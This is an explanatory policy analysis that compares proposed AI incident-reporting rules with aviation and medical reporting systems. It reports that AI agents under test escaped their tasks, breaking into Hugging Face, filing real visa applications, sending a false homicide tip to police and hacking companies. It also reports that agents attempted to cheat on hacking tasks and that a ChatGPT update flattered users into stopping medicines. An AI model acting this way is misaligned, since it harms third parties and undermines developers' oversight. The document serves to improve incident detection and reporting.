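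The visa forms were a near miss, or at most a harm event that wasted a little of someone's time. But their cause was similar to that of the Hugging Face break-in. In both cases, the test gave agents a task they could not complete as intended, and the agents carried on outside the test. An engineer trying to prevent another break-in would want to know about the visa forms, especially the single application in May.

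Anthropic disclosed another episode, in which a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police found out in early October. Even if California's and New York's laws had covered the tip, their limits of 15 days and 72 hours would not have shortened most of that delay, because neither period can start until the developer discovers the event.

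The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had created days earlier, quickly demanded that developers immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. It called disclosure "not optional", according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). However, no federal law clearly requires such reports, and the task force appointed an official to design a reporting process only after making the demand.

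On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published more precise guidance. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. The practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, preserving evidence, strengthening containment before restarting the agents and notifying the government. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the document as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments in which companies test AI.

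The guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The definition does not require harm, and it excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent into acting. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, whereas "near miss" usually means an event that came close to causing harm. The visa forms case is a near miss in the usual sense but probably a control incident under the federal definition.

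| Definition | Deciding words | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident (no legal force) | Harm of any severity | Incident | Probably a hazard |
| California SB 53, loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| California SB 53, deception | Deceiving the developer; materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable, but officials say not reportable | Not reportable on the known facts |
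| EU AI Act serious incident | Serious harm to property | Unclear | Not reportable |
| OpenAI's proposed amendment | Could bypass a third party's security controls | Covered | Not covered, since anyone can fill in the form |
| Federal control incident (voluntary) | Significant uninstructed actions | Incident | Probably an incident |

Only the federal definition is likely to treat both cases as incidents. It is voluntary, and the developer decides whether an action was "significant".

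### Whether to widen the duty

GovAI argues that reporting should be mandatory for many more events. Its brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent responsible.
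5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect those who report from some legal consequences.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would probably have made it mandatory to report the visa forms, and the second and third would have dealt with the main gaps in the Hugging Face case. Better tracing might also have helped Hugging Face, which had to fight off the attack before anyone knew whose agents were behind it.

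Companies have disclosed a lot without any clear duty to do so. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta reported breakouts of their own. But voluntary disclosure has often been slow. Fischer and Presta give two examples. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the message to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

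Opponents of a wider duty object first to the burden. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that, while SB 53 was before the legislature, they complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, questions OpenAI's motives, because stricter rules would be harder for smaller competitors to afford and could protect its lead. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays", but most of that comes from securing and monitoring tests. Reporting what the monitors find should cost much less. The objection about burden therefore applies more to OpenAI's own proposal, which would make monitoring compulsory, than to a duty to report incidents a company already knows about.

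Trivial reports are a more serious problem. The storage area that the agents used as their main message board held about 20 million entries, of which some 1.2 million belonged to messages and files. Most of the rest appeared to come from attempts to cheat on hacking tasks, according to Wijk and colleagues. If every uninstructed action were reportable, one week of testing could produce more reports than a regulator could handle, much as 30,000 reports a year can overwhelm a hospital. A duty to report only when an agent acted on somebody else's live system would exclude most of this activity and still cover both the break-in and the visa forms. Like OpenAI's proposal, however, it would not cover agents that had taken over part of the developer's own network but had not yet left it.

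The hardest objection to answer is that reports create legal exposure. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. OpenAI published a report on the break-in and let in outside investigators. California sued the company less than three months after the investigators' findings appeared. Whatever the merits of the suit, lawyers at other AI companies could reasonably advise their clients to write down less.

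GovAI's safe harbor is meant to remove that fear, but it could also protect a company that had ignored warnings for months. Bonta's suit concerns OpenAI's safeguards, which the voluntary investigation had to leave out. If a safe harbor had prevented the suit, California would have lost one of its few ways to find out whether those safeguards were adequate.

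## Aviation: accidents, serious incidents and confidential reports

Aviation has dealt for half a century with the problem that people who report mistakes openly can expose themselves to legal action. In the United States, a pilot can report her own mistake to an agency with no power to punish her, and the body that investigates crashes does not decide who was to blame. Airlines must also report some malfunctions immediately, even when no one on board is hurt.

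### What airlines must report

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international definitions in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. An accident is an occurrence between the time anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has left it, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft sustains major damage or goes missing. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's accident investigators (BAAI), adds that the injury must result from being in the aircraft, touching part of it or standing in its jet blast. A passenger's fatal heart attack therefore does not count. ICAO classifies an injury as fatal if the person dies within 30 days, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety library.

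In aviation, an incident is any occurrence other than an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operation", a definition reproduced in the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Aircraft Accident and Incidents*. *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, describes a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". Annex 13 uses "serious incident" for a near miss, while the EU AI Act uses the same term for an event that has already done serious harm.

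Investigators can disagree about what counts as a "high probability" of an accident. Hong Kong's investigation authority, the AAIA, identifies the most credible way the event could have become an accident, then assesses how effective the remaining defences were. If few or none remained, the event may be a serious incident. The same method would suit cases where an AI agent escapes from a test. An investigator would ask what the agent could credibly have done next and which safeguards were still working.

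US law relies less on judgement of this kind. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, the text of the federal rule, lists events that an aircraft's operator must report immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US crash investigator. They include:

- a malfunction or failure of the flight controls
- a fire in flight
- a crew member too ill or injured to do their job
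- engine debris that escapes anywhere except through the exhaust
- the loss of more than half of the cockpit's electronic displays
- an airline flight that lands on a taxiway or the wrong runway.

None of these requires an injury. If a crew puts out a small fire in ten seconds and lands on time, the airline still has to tell the NTSB. These triggers are unconditional, and California's SB 53 has almost none like them. A few entries on the list set a threshold. Damage to other people's property counts only above $25,000, and a collision-avoidance alarm counts only if the pilot had to obey it to avert a "substantial risk" of collision.

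The first notification covers little more than the aircraft, the people aboard, the place, the time and what happened. The operator must then file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but needs to file one for a listed incident only if the NTSB asks. Meanwhile, the operator must preserve the flight recorders, maintenance records and internal documents. An AI law could copy this division almost unchanged by requiring a short notice and preserved logs for every listed event, and a full report for some.

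The list covers only the events its drafters thought of. The dispatcher in the invented example who corrected a wrong weight before take-off would have nothing to report under it, and neither would most pilots who misread a chart and noticed in time. Aviation collects those cases through a confidential reporting system, which the US government created after a crash that one airline's pilots could have warned about.

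### The near miss before TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Washington's Dulles airport in bad weather. The controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 miles out. The pilots took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet at once. The controller thought the pilots were responsible for staying clear of high ground. The Boeing 727 hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

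About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same ridge. The crew reported it under a scheme United had just started, and United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began to receive the reports instead. NASA knew about aviation and had no power over pilots. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. A report goes through five steps:

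1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, dispatcher or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of something unsafe, including their own error.
2. Analysts read it. If it describes a continuing danger, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix the problem, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, with a date stamp. That slip is the reporter's proof of having filed.
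5. Many of the accounts go into a public database, and NASA uses some of them in research and in a monthly newsletter for flight crews.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the report in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from a radar record, it can still record a violation but will not normally impose a fine or suspend a licence, provided the reporter filed within ten days.

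The second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal that the person is unfit to do the job, and if the FAA had not found the same person in violation in the previous five years. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports about them to the authorities with the names still attached.

One objection to GovAI's safe harbor is that it could shelter a company that had ignored warnings for months. A waiver with the ASRS's conditions would not protect such a company, because its conduct would no longer be inadvertent. The waiver also would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, if "accident" includes any event that did real damage. It might have covered the single visa application in May, which was the earlier and less harmful warning.

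Voluntary reports are good evidence that a danger exists, but poor evidence of how common it is. Thirty reports about one runway may mean that the runway is confusing, or that the pilots who use it are more conscientious about reporting problems. NASA warns readers not to calculate rates from its database of these reports.

### When almost everyone reports

Aviation reporting is close to complete for some types of event. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer's 2015 estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Hospital reporting systems, by comparison, pick up 7–15% of the cases in which care injured a patient.

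The figure is high partly because the FAA draws on multiple sources. Most strike reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that others had already filed. More generally, the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, from flight attendants to its own employees.

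The other reasons are probably specific to bird strikes. A strike often leaves a dent or a carcass, several people may notice it, and it is rarely anyone's fault. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how often pilots report their own errors. It is more useful as a guide to which AI incidents a register would be likely to capture. A break-in at another company has a victim that may detect it first, as Hugging Face did. If a model falsifies a log inside its developer's network, no outsider witnesses it, so a register would depend on the developer's staff to report it.

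Powel, in *AI and Data 4 Safety*, calls occurrence reporting "enormously effective" and part of the reason fatalities have fallen since the 1970s. Powel manages safety data at EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. Reporting surely helped, but over the same decades aircraft also got better engines and alarms that warn of rising ground, and no experiment has separated the effect of reporting from the effect of these improvements.

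### How aviation estimates risk

Airlines usually rate everyday hazards on a matrix. ICAO's example has five levels of probability, from extremely improbable to frequent, and five of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Managers use the square where the two meet to classify the risk as acceptable, tolerable with precautions or intolerable. An event that is "remote" but catastrophic is intolerable, while a frequent but negligible one is tolerable. The method is quick, but the rating depends heavily on the judgement of the person who picks the square.

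Aircraft designers face a stricter, numerical version. Regulators set a maximum average probability for each failure according to how bad its effects would be. The last column of the table below applies those limits to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | One such failure at the limit, across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
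| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Every 12 days |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | Every 3.3 years |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Every 333 years |

The billion comes from a rough calculation. When regulators developed the target, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per 10 million hours from all system failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one per billion hours. If all 100 were at the limit, the invented fleet would still lose an aircraft every 3.3 years on average.

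Manufacturers cannot test whether an aircraft meets the target by flying it, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of components, often using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to the faults that could cause it. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and do so independently, multiplying the rates gives a one in 10 billion chance that both fail in the same hour. The rates cannot be multiplied this way if the systems share a power supply, because one fault could disable both, and the true risk may be thousands of times higher.

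For that reason, regulators also set requirements that do not depend on probabilities. No single fault, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic failure. Every airliner must also pass a deterministic take-off test, in which the designer assumes that an engine fails at the worst moment, close to the speed beyond which the pilot can no longer stop on the runway. The aircraft must be able to stop in the distance available if the engine fails below that speed, and if it fails above that speed, the aircraft must be able to continue on the remaining power, reach 35 feet by the end of the required take-off distance and keep climbing.

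Touzet and colleagues found that all five sectors they compared use both deterministic and probabilistic methods. This combination still depends on someone assigning each failure the right severity level, and with the Boeing 737 MAX a failure was assigned the wrong one.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. MCAS used one sensor at a time. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The ban on single points of failure applies only to catastrophic failures, so this rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would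 set off at the same time.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using to push the nose down, and landed safely. In the aircraft's log they noted several warnings, but not the stall alarm that had shaken the control column throughout the flight, or the switches they had used to regain control. Indonesian investigators later concluded that the flight was a serious incident under Annex 13, but nobody treated it as one that night. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

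The FAA responded with an emergency directive on how pilots should handle the fault. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over some 45 years of service, or one every three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

Pilots also filed ASRS reports about the MAX that autumn. One captain complained that the flight manual was inadequate. Others said the nose dropped just after they switched on the autopilot. Those events probably had another cause, because MCAS does not operate with the autopilot on. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people.

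The report after the Bali flight was incomplete, and a better one might have kept the aircraft on the ground. The second crash is harder to blame on missing information. By then the FAA knew the cause of the first and had a written estimate that more would follow. The estimate was probably too low, since an average of one crash every three years implies less than a one-in-ten chance of another within the next three months. Even that estimate was alarming, but it did not require officials to ground the aircraft, and they issued a warning instead. The warning would work only if pilots responded quickly and correctly, which was also the assumption behind the original severity rating.

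An AI developer could repeat this sequence even if it filed every report on time. If a safety team estimates that a deployed model has a 5% chance of causing a serious breach this year, the estimate won't reduce the risk unless someone has a duty to act on it. That duty is easier to assign before the estimate arrives, because afterwards the developer knows what withdrawing the model would cost but not whether an accident would happen.

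### Keeping the investigator separate

In aviation, airlines fly the aircraft, a regulator such as the FAA writes and enforces the rules, and a separate body such as the NTSB investigates accidents. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them.

The investigator also has to be free to criticise the regulator. After TWA 514, the NTSB listed among the contributing factors that the FAA had known for years about the confusion over approach clearances and had not resolved it. An investigator inside the FAA would have found it difficult to publish that finding. However, the NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA may decline to make them. The 737 MAX accidents exposed a second weakness. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so although it was formally separate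 from the manufacturer, it depended on Boeing for much of its knowledge of the design.

Under Annex 13, an investigation exists to prevent accidents, and naming a cause does not assign fault or liability. US law supports this by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Families can still sue the airline and use the factual records that investigators collected, and the FAA can still bring its own enforcement case. No equivalent rule protected OpenAI when it let outside investigators examine the July break-in.

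Investigators also share results in a common format. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, the investigating country sends ICAO a coded record with the aircraft model, the phase of flight and the type of occurrence. One code covers aircraft that fly into the ground under the crew's control, as TWA 514 did, so an analyst can find similar cases worldwide. Analysts cannot yet do this with the AI Incident Database because its editors have not applied any one classification to the whole collection.

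### Applying aviation's rules to the EU AI Act

Michael Chatzipanagiotis proposes borrowing these arrangements for Europe in *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (2026). According to Ansari's summary, he argues that the EU could substantially improve its AI rules by separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities.

The EU's aviation reporting regulation makes prevention the sole objective and rules out attributing blame or liability, whereas the European Commission lists the aim to "ensure accountability" alongside detecting risks early for Article 73 of the AI Act. A provider of a high-risk AI system will have to report to the authority that enforces the Act, and then carry out its own investigation. For general-purpose models, act legal notes that the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is useful,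 but much weaker than a promise not to use the report in enforcement.

Separating reports from liability is the harder of the two proposals to apply to AI, because aviation's version protects individuals. A pilot fears losing her licence, and the state that issues it can promise not to suspend or revoke it. AI engineers have no licence and are more likely to fear their employers, who in turn fear fines and lawsuits. An AI version would therefore need a ban on retaliation against engineers who report and, separately, some limit on how regulators and courts could use a company's own reports.

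Confidentiality would also be difficult for AI incident reports. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report usually hides its author. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If a report described 1,200 agents running a hacking benchmark, readers in the industry could guess the company, and the company could often guess the employee.

Pilots also have a reason to report hazards that doesn't depend on the law, because they are on the aircraft. A pilot who hears about a confusing approach at Dulles may fly it next week. AI developers seldom face physical danger from their own mistakes, and the people who do, such as a patient given the wrong dose, usually cannot see what the model did. People would therefore have much less of this motive to report to a voluntary AI system, which is an argument for making at least some reports compulsory.

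Aviation's operating conditions are also unusually uniform. Crews use the same airports, standard phrases and a small number of aircraft types, so one pilot's warning applies directly to thousands of others. Copies of a single AI model are more alike than any two aircraft, so they all share the same flaws. But a hospital and a bank that use the same model may share no procedures or vocabulary, so a lesson about how one uses it may not apply to the other. Lessons about testing seem to apply more widely, since the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications had similar causes at two different companies.

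Deciding what to count is a larger obstacle for risk estimates than for reports. A flight begins and ends, and airlines know how many they operate. The equivalent unit for 1,200 agents that exchange messages for six days is not obvious. They could count as one operation, 1,200 runs or several million actions, and each choice would give a different failure rate. A more fundamental problem with the billion-hour target is that it assumes engineers can calculate a system's risk from components they understand. Touzet and colleagues quote a comparison of general-purpose models to "growing brains or biological cells" rather than aeroplanes. A developer also cannot multiply the failure rates of two copies of a model as if they were independent, since both may fail on the same input.

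None of these differences weakens the case for an independent investigator. The investigators at OpenAI could examine only questions agreed with the company. An authority with the NTSB's legal powers could have secured the records and chosen its own questions. It would need to work faster than aviation investigators, who often take a year or more to publish a final report. The aircraft type is still flying by then, but a developer may have replaced an AI model.

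Regulators who copy aviation's system for AI can also easily choose the wrong investigator. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) bases its proposed US scheme partly on the NTSB's investigations and the FAA's rule-making. Developers would have to write a case that a system is safe for national security before releasing it to the public, and then report any event that weakened that case, including near misses, within 24 hours of discovering it. The paper uses aviation as a template because its worst disasters, like the worst AI disasters, could kill thousands of people quickly. That similarity supports having a strict regime, but it does not show which features of aviation's regime made flying safer. Ortega assigns both the investigation and the power to order changes to "a government agency". If one agency did both, a developer would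 give its evidence to the body that could act against it, and that body would investigate failures that its own earlier orders might have caused.

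## Medicine: adverse events, device malfunctions and public health alerts

A treatment's role in a patient's harm is often less obvious than an aircraft's role in a crash, because most patients were ill before treatment began. If a 70-year-old has a heart attack a week after starting a new drug, the drug may or may not have caused it. Medicine has several definitions of a reportable event, which differ partly in how likely it must be that the treatment caused the harm.

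The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for drugs on the market, drugs in trials and medical devices. Hospitals and national health authorities follow their own rules.

| Rule | Reportable event | Evidence of cause | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, drugs on the market | Adverse event that is both serious and unexpected | None needed | 15 days |
| FDA, drugs in trials | Suspected adverse reaction that is both serious and unexpected | Some evidence that the drug caused it | 15 days; 7 if fatal or life-threatening |
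| FDA, device manufacturers | Death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | The device may have contributed | 30 days; 5 working days in urgent cases |
| US hospitals, sentinel events | Death, permanent harm or severe harm | The illness does not explain it | Reporting is voluntary |
| International Health Regulations, always-notify list | One case of any of four diseases | None needed | 24 hours |

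### Adverse events and adverse reactions

*IND safety reporting*, the federal rule in the eCFR for drugs in trials, defines an adverse event as anything medically bad that happens to someone using a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". An adverse reaction is an adverse event that the drug caused. An adverse event is a suspected adverse reaction if evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the drug caused it.

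*Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* quotes the World Health Organization's definition of an adverse reaction, which covers only harm at normal doses. The FDA's rule for drugs on the market, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, is much broader and includes overdoses, drug abuse, withdrawal symptoms and cases in which the drug failed to work.

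A company selling a drug must report a patient's heart attack without first deciding whether the drug caused it. A doctor usually cannot tell from one patient, but an analyst comparing thousands of reports sometimes can, provided that doctors and companies have also reported the doubtful cases. To make reporting these cases easier, the rule states that a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm.

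In a clinical trial, the FDA asks for evidence that the drug may have caused the adverse event, because a trial can provide it. A single case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as severe liver injury is. Heart attacks among elderly patients also happen without the drug, so the company must show that they are more frequent among patients taking it than in a control group.

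Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies something close to the trial standard to products on the market, since it requires a report only when the provider finds that a causal link is at least reasonably likely. The FDA's approach to marketed drugs fits AI providers' situation better, because they seldom have a control group and see only their own cases.

### Serious and unexpected

The FDA would receive too many reports if it accepted every adverse event, so it sorts them with two tests. An event is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors may also count an event that needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes, such as an allergic reaction that required intensive care in an emergency room. Most near misses do not qualify as serious, since an event is not life-threatening merely because a more severe form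 of it could have killed the patient.

An adverse event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it with the same severity and detail. If the label mentions only hepatitis and a patient's liver tissue dies, the event is unexpected. An unlisted reaction counts as unexpected even if the company could have predicted it from the drug's chemistry.

The company has 15 calendar days from first receiving the information to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. It sends the rest in batches, every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. A serious bleed in a patient taking a blood thinner can therefore wait for the next batch, because the label warns about it. This lets FDA staff look first at the serious events that the label doesn't mention.

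The trial rule has two further triggers with no close equivalent in the AI incident laws. Companies must report a hazard when laboratory or animal findings, such as signs that the drug causes cancer, suggest a significant risk to people. They must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction they already knew about. A similar rule for AI could catch a standing condition, where no single case is remarkable but the cases become more common.

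### Malfunctions that hurt nobody

The device rule goes further than the drug rules in covering near misses. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer must report a malfunction, even one that hurt nobody, if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) tells companies to presume that a malfunction will recur, and to report it if a recurrence would have a more than remote chance of causing death or serious injury. Companies therefore don't have to estimate the likelihood of recurrence, which is one of the estimates they would be most tempted to make in their own favour. Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the company must report every further case until two years have passed without another death or serious injury, or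 until it has data showing that the danger is remote.

Suppose the FDA classifies the invented hospitals' ordering software as a device. Pharmacists caught 22 of its 25 tenfold overdoses before they reached a patient. For any drug that is dangerous at ten times the dose, the manufacturer would have to report every error it learned of, including those the pharmacists caught. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries from devices within 10 working days, but they have no duty to report malfunctions, so the manufacturer might never learn of the errors the pharmacists caught.

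The FDA's reporting rules also cover mistakes by users, which the agency reasons often reflect poor labelling or design. A company must report a user's mistake if it leads to death or serious injury, but need not report one that was purely the user's and did no such harm. Under this rule, an AI developer would have to report a death even if it blamed the user's prompt.

A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or perform as intended, but this definition has a weakness when applied to AI. If software finds 90% of tumours on a scan, as its maker claims, it misses one in ten without malfunctioning. If a patient dies after a miss, the death may be reportable, but someone must realise months later that the software had read the scan. If a new scanner cuts the rate to 80% at one hospital, the software is failing, but each miss looks the same as those its maker had allowed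 for. The device rule is therefore probably poor at catching a decline in accuracy, though it is good at catching breakdowns.

The recurrence test could still improve AI laws such as California's SB 53, depending on which harm lawmakers apply it to. Another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be unlikely to injure anyone but quite likely to compromise somebody's confidential data.

### Sentinel events and the always-notify list

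The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, uses the term "sentinel event" for an event in which a patient suffers death, permanent harm or severe harm that the natural course of the illness does not explain. A few events, such as surgery on the wrong patient, count regardless of how much harm they cause. The hospital has 45 working days to find the root causes and plan a remedy. It does not have to report the event to the Commission, so the definition mainly determines when a hospital must investigate itself.

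Governments follow a stricter rule for four diseases. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, requires a state to notify the World Health Organization of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, within 24 hours of assessing it. For other outbreaks, officials must notify the organization if they answer yes to at least two of four questions: whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

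Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, treat the list as the clearest precedent for reporting before harm has spread, and model part of an AI reporting rule on it. The list works without requiring officials to forecast anything, because a laboratory can confirm each disease and because even one case of smallpox, which no longer circulates anywhere, is an emergency. An AI version would need events that engineers can identify just as reliably. The theft of a model's weights might qualify, but an event defined by the test in California's deception clause, "materially increased catastrophic risk", would not.

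### One signal worked through

Regulators search drug reports for signals, which are pairs of a drug and a reaction that appear together more often than expected. A simple measure of this is the proportional reporting ratio. In an invented example, a register holds 101,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a new painkiller.

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
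| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 3% of the painkiller's reports (30 of 1,000) and 0.5% of the reports for other drugs (500 of 100,000), a ratio of 6. At the other drugs' rate, about five of the painkiller's reports would mention liver failure instead of 30.

A common rule of thumb is to flag a pair that has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which means chance is an unlikely explanation. Here chi-squared is about 119, and the regulator should investigate.

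It should not conclude that the painkiller makes liver failure six times as likely, because the table does not record how many people took the drug or why they took it. Thirty cases among 10,000 patients would be alarming, but 30 among 10 million might be fewer than doctors would see without the drug. If doctors prefer this painkiller for patients with liver disease, the disease may account for the whole excess.

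The ratio can also change without any change in the number of liver failures. Suppose a news story prompts 2,000 more people to report headaches from the painkiller. Liver failure then accounts for 30 of 3,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio drops from 6 to 2. A drug that doubled the risk of every reaction might show no signal, because each reaction would keep its usual share of the reports.

The method's main advantage for AI is that it needs no count of users. A register of AI incidents could compare models and types of failure in the same way, and might find, for example, that wrong doses make up an unusually large share of one model's reports. The register would need consistent categories of failure, which the AI Incident Database lacks. The method also could not identify a model that was worse than its rivals at everything.

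### From vaccine reports to algorithms

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this kind of detection to biased algorithms, whose victims cannot recognise a pattern from their own case alone. People report decisions they think were wrong, and a statistical test checks whether any group files a disproportionate number of reports.

The comparison is with the people who used the system, not with reports about other systems. If a group makes up 10% of a bank's applicants and 17.5% of the reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Some of that may only mean that its members complain more readily. The method therefore needs an assumption about reporting behaviour:

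relative rate of harm = over-representation ÷ relative readiness to report

If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful decision as the average, its members are harmed at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. If it files 1.75 times as many, the apparent discrimination disappears. Deciding which assumption is right requires evidence beyond the reports.

The test runs again after every report, and its threshold accounts for the repeated testing and the number of groups. Dai and colleagues tried it on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested 29 groups by age and sex, and limited the chance of any false alarm to 10%. One version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Published studies did not confirm until later that young men were the worst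 affected.

The experiment benefited from hindsight because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They also tested the method on mortgage decisions, but they assumed how people would report instead of using real complaints. The results are encouraging evidence that the statistics work, but little evidence of whether rejected applicants would report.

A companion paper, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to general-purpose AI. It contrasts two American registers. The consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer it, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement that followed from patterns in the complaints. The vaccine register was designed to detect patterns across reports. Dai and colleagues want AI reporting to follow the vaccine model, but know of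 no public system in mainstream use that does.

ChatGPT users improvised a reporting system in April 2025, after an OpenAI update made the chatbot flatter people and encourage some to stop taking their medicines. So many users posted examples that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people described on Reddit how ChatGPT had fed relatives' delusions over weeks or months, but these accounts brought no comparably quick response. The paper acknowledges that the second problem was harder to fix, but suggests that the response may also have been slower because the reports appeared as a series of personal stories, whereas the flattery was funny and easy to reproduce in a screenshot. A register should make it possible to detect harms that are neither funny nor easy to screenshot.

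### How much goes unreported

All these methods depend on people filing reports, which they usually don't do. Hazell and Shakir's review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), collected studies comparing voluntary reports with the reactions researchers found by intensive monitoring. Across 37 studies in 12 countries, a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. At that rate, the painkiller's 30 reports would represent 500 cases.

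Even severe drug reactions are not reliably reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% of these episodes reached the national register. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. Reporting rates vary too widely for anyone to recover the true number of reactions by multiplying reports by a fixed factor.

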